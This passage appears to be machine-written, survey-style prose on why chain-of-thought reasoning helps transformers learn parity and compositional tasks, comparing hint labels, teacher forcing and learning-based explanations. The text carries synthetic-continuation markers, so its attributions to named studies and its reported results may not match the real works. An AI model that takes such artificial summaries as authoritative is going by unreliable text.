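| Model reads results back | Kim and Suzuki: stays at chance. Ran-Milo and colleagues: succeeds with enough easy examples | CoT with teacher forcing: best |

Hints helped, but the hint models did not match the CoT models, which suggests that CoT supplies both extra labels and extra computation. The harder hint labels make it difficult to tell how much each contributes.

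Kim and Suzuki's "direct" model is the opposite of the hint condition. It applied its layer to its own output 31 times to find the parity of 32 hidden bits out of 64. This gave it enough serial steps, but it learned nothing when its only label was the final answer. Adding labels for the intermediate parities reduced the errors on them, but the final answer stayed at chance because mistakes in early steps caused errors in later ones. The model succeeded when training supplied the correct earlier results, or when a filter blocked each level of the calculation until the level below it worked.

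*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) shows the opposite case, in which CoT helps with no additional learning. A one-layer transformer first learned even pairs, which amounts to checking whether the first and last letters of a string match. On a string of two letters, this is XOR. Feeding the model's output back in with the next letter gives the running parity, so the same weights compute the parity of a whole string without any training on parity.

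More training should also help distinguish the two explanations. If a single forward pass can compute the function, a better training method may close the gap, as repeated passes over the training data did for six hidden bits. If it can't, the gap should remain on long enough inputs. The failure of models without CoT to compose permutations fits both explanations. If Prystawski and colleagues are right, the gain from CoT should shrink when the training texts mention the distant facts together, even if the model and the question stay the same.

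The accounts are compatible because they answer different questions. Ran-Milo and colleagues combine two of them in one argument, using a circuit bound to show that the model has to write steps and an analysis of training to show when it learns to write the right ones.

Which explanation applies to a particular language model depends on the task. Kurtulush's largest model failed most of the longer word problems when it had to answer at once. It had many layers for each step, so a shortage of serial depth is an unlikely cause. The learning explanations predict this failure, because texts rarely state the answer to such a problem without the working.
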